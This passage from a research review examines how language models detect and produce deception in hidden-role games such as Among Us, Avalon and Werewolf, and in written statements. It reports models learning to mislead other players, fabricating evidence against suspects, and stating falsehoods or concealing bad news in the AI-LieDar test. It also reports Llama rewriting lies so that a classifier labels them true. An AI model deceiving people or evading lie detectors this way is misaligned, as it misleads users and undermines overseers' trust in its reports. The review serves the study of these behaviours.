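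The choice of theory greatly changed how often the models labelled statements true, but it had little effect on accuracy. Models guided by truth-default theory labelled 88.1% of statements true, compared with 32.2% for models guided by the verifiability approach, which is based on checkable details. Average accuracy stayed between 50.9% and 58.8% for all seven theories. Markowitz and Levine conclude that the theories mainly gave the models a rule for answering when they couldn't distinguish true statements from false ones.

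More capable models may not solve the problem. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) found no notable gain in accuracy from larger models. The much stronger models released since then may be better at comparing a statement with other evidence, but a short statement about a friend may not contain enough information to reveal a lie.

### Finding the liar in a game

Games with hidden roles offer more evidence of deception, because players can compare what others say with what they do. In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on a simplified version of *Among Us*. Four crewmates carry out tasks while one impostor tries to kill them. The crewmates win by finishing the tasks or voting out the impostor.

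The researchers added two training signals to the reward for winning. For listening, the crewmates had to name the impostor before the discussion and after each message, and training made the correct answer more likely. For speaking, a crewmate earned

(crewmates' total belief in the true impostor after the message) − (the total before it).

If three crewmates' probabilities for the true impostor were 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2 before a message and 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4 after it, the total would rise from 0.9 to 1.5 and the speaker would earn 0.6.

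When rewarded only for winning, the model voted almost at random, even if it had started with some ability to identify impostors. Adding the listening signal greatly raised its win rate. Adding the speaking reward raised it a little more, and the model trained with the full method won twice as often as the one rewarded only for winning. Most of the improvement therefore came from telling the model who the impostor was, feedback that labelled recordings can also provide.

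The impostor did not learn during this first round. In later rounds, the researchers trained impostors to mislead the crewmates, and trained new crewmates against them. The crewmates' win rate settled between 51% and 56%, and the first-round crewmates were already fairly robust against the trained impostors. Practice against adaptive liars added little here, though these liars were small models that mostly copied the crewmates' way of talking and accused someone else. The crewmates also learned to deceive by making up evidence against the player they suspected.

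Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, also found that a reward for winning was unreliable. Their models played six hidden-role games against fixed opponents, and most showed no steady improvement. In the game Avalon, one role, the Assassin, improved clearly. The Assassin can win at the end by identifying the player with the role of Merlin, so rewarding it for winning largely means rewarding it for working out another player's role.

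Zhang and colleagues then trained models only to read game transcripts and name the hidden roles. One Qwen model's accuracy rose from about 55% to 78% in Avalon and from 46% to 65% in Werewolf. In another experiment, most of the improvement in Werewolf came later in the game, when there was more evidence to combine. This training signal is not adversarial, although the transcripts came from games in which some players were trying to mislead the others.

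### What a fixed opponent taught

*Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a reward for winning worked much better. The researchers first trained Qwen3-4B to imitate stronger models' turns in 292 games that those models had won. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on three hidden-role games. Gemma-3-27B, a larger model that did not learn, always played the opposing side, and frozen copies of the imitation-trained model played the learner's teammates.

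He and colleagues tested the model on those three games and on three new ones. They also measured detection separately from winning by counting how many of the majority's votes went to a hidden player.

| Measure | Untrained | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won, trained games | 33% | 57% | 81% |
| Games won, new games | 39% | 40% | 54% |
| Votes for a hidden player, trained games | 41% | 63% | 82% |
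| Votes for a hidden player, new games | 38% | 47% | 64% |

Imitation alone provided about half the improvement in voting on the trained games and a third on the new ones. The rest came after the model began to face an opponent that never adapted to it. The model did worse with self-play, winning at most 43% of the new games, and training later collapsed. In SPIRAL, by contrast, self-play improved reasoning and fixed opponents did not. The results may differ because imitation had already made He and colleagues' model good enough to win many games against its fixed opponent.

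The voting figures overstate how much the model learned about lies. Each night in Werewolves, a player called the Seer secretly learns whether one other player is a werewolf. After training, Seers revealed what they knew in 63% of cases, up from 35% after imitation. The other villagers could then vote correctly by following the Seer, without recognising any lie themselves.

The gains on new games were also unstable. The 54% was the peak of the main run, and 60 updates later it had fallen to 45%. A second run ended at 38%, although ten runs with a lighter version of the training averaged 46%.

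The most informative test used a new opponent, Qwen3.8-27B. When the model had to find the hidden players, reinforcement learning raised its win rate from 41% to 57%, about the same gain as against Gemma, its training opponent. When the model played on the hidden side, its win rate stayed at 37.5%, although it had risen from 52% to 74% against Gemma. Only the gain in detection carried over to the new opponent, which suggests that the model had not mainly learned one liar's habits.

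### Deceiving without learning to detect

Language models can deceive without competitive practice. Thilo Hagendorff reported in 2024 that they had begun to do so in simple written scenarios. Before the model studied by He et al. had trained on any of their games, it stated outright falsehoods in 62% of conversations in AI-LieDar, a test in which an assistant has a reason to hide bad news. Imitating winning players lowered this to 47%, and reinforcement learning then lowered it to 31%. But during reinforcement learning, concealment and evasion rose from 27% to 45% and the share of truthful answers hardly changed, so competition altered how the model deceived more than how often.

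Learning to deceive does not seem to teach a system to detect deception. Llama rewrote lies so that Pfründer and colleagues' classifier labelled nine out of ten as true, but when it rewrote true stories to sound like lies, it succeeded only 4.2% of the time, compared with 52.2% for people. People added or removed signs of lying depending on the goal, while Llama made much the same changes for both goals, such as adding sensory detail, which made any story more believable. It could therefore produce convincing lies without having learned what makes a story sound false.

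Mirakhor's *Among Us* benchmark also separates skill at detecting deception from skill at deceiving, in models with no training on the game. Crewmates' ratings, which were based on wins, correlated strongly with how well they detected impostors (0.81). Impostors' ratings correlated only weakly with how well they deceived (0.22), because an impostor can win by surviving without fooling anyone. Among the open models, larger ones were better at detecting impostors but not at deceiving. If greater size alone improves detection, at least some of the skill doesn't require practice against liars.

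Practice may even improve deception while making detection worse. In *Social Gym and SPARTAN*, GPT-5-mini played hidden-role games against itself and wrote down strategic lessons to use in later games. Averaged over three games, the hidden side's win rate rose from 24% to 36% when it used the first set of lessons, but the majority's fell from 76% to 66% when it used them. Each test had only 30 games, so these differences are uncertain.

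Truth-default theory suggests why a system might be better at lying than at detecting lies. A liar with a trusting listener only has to avoid arousing suspicion, and a fluent, detailed story is usually enough. In *Among Us*, everyone knows there is an impostor, so fluency helps much less. In both settings, detecting a lie is harder than telling one, because honest people can also be vague or inconsistent.
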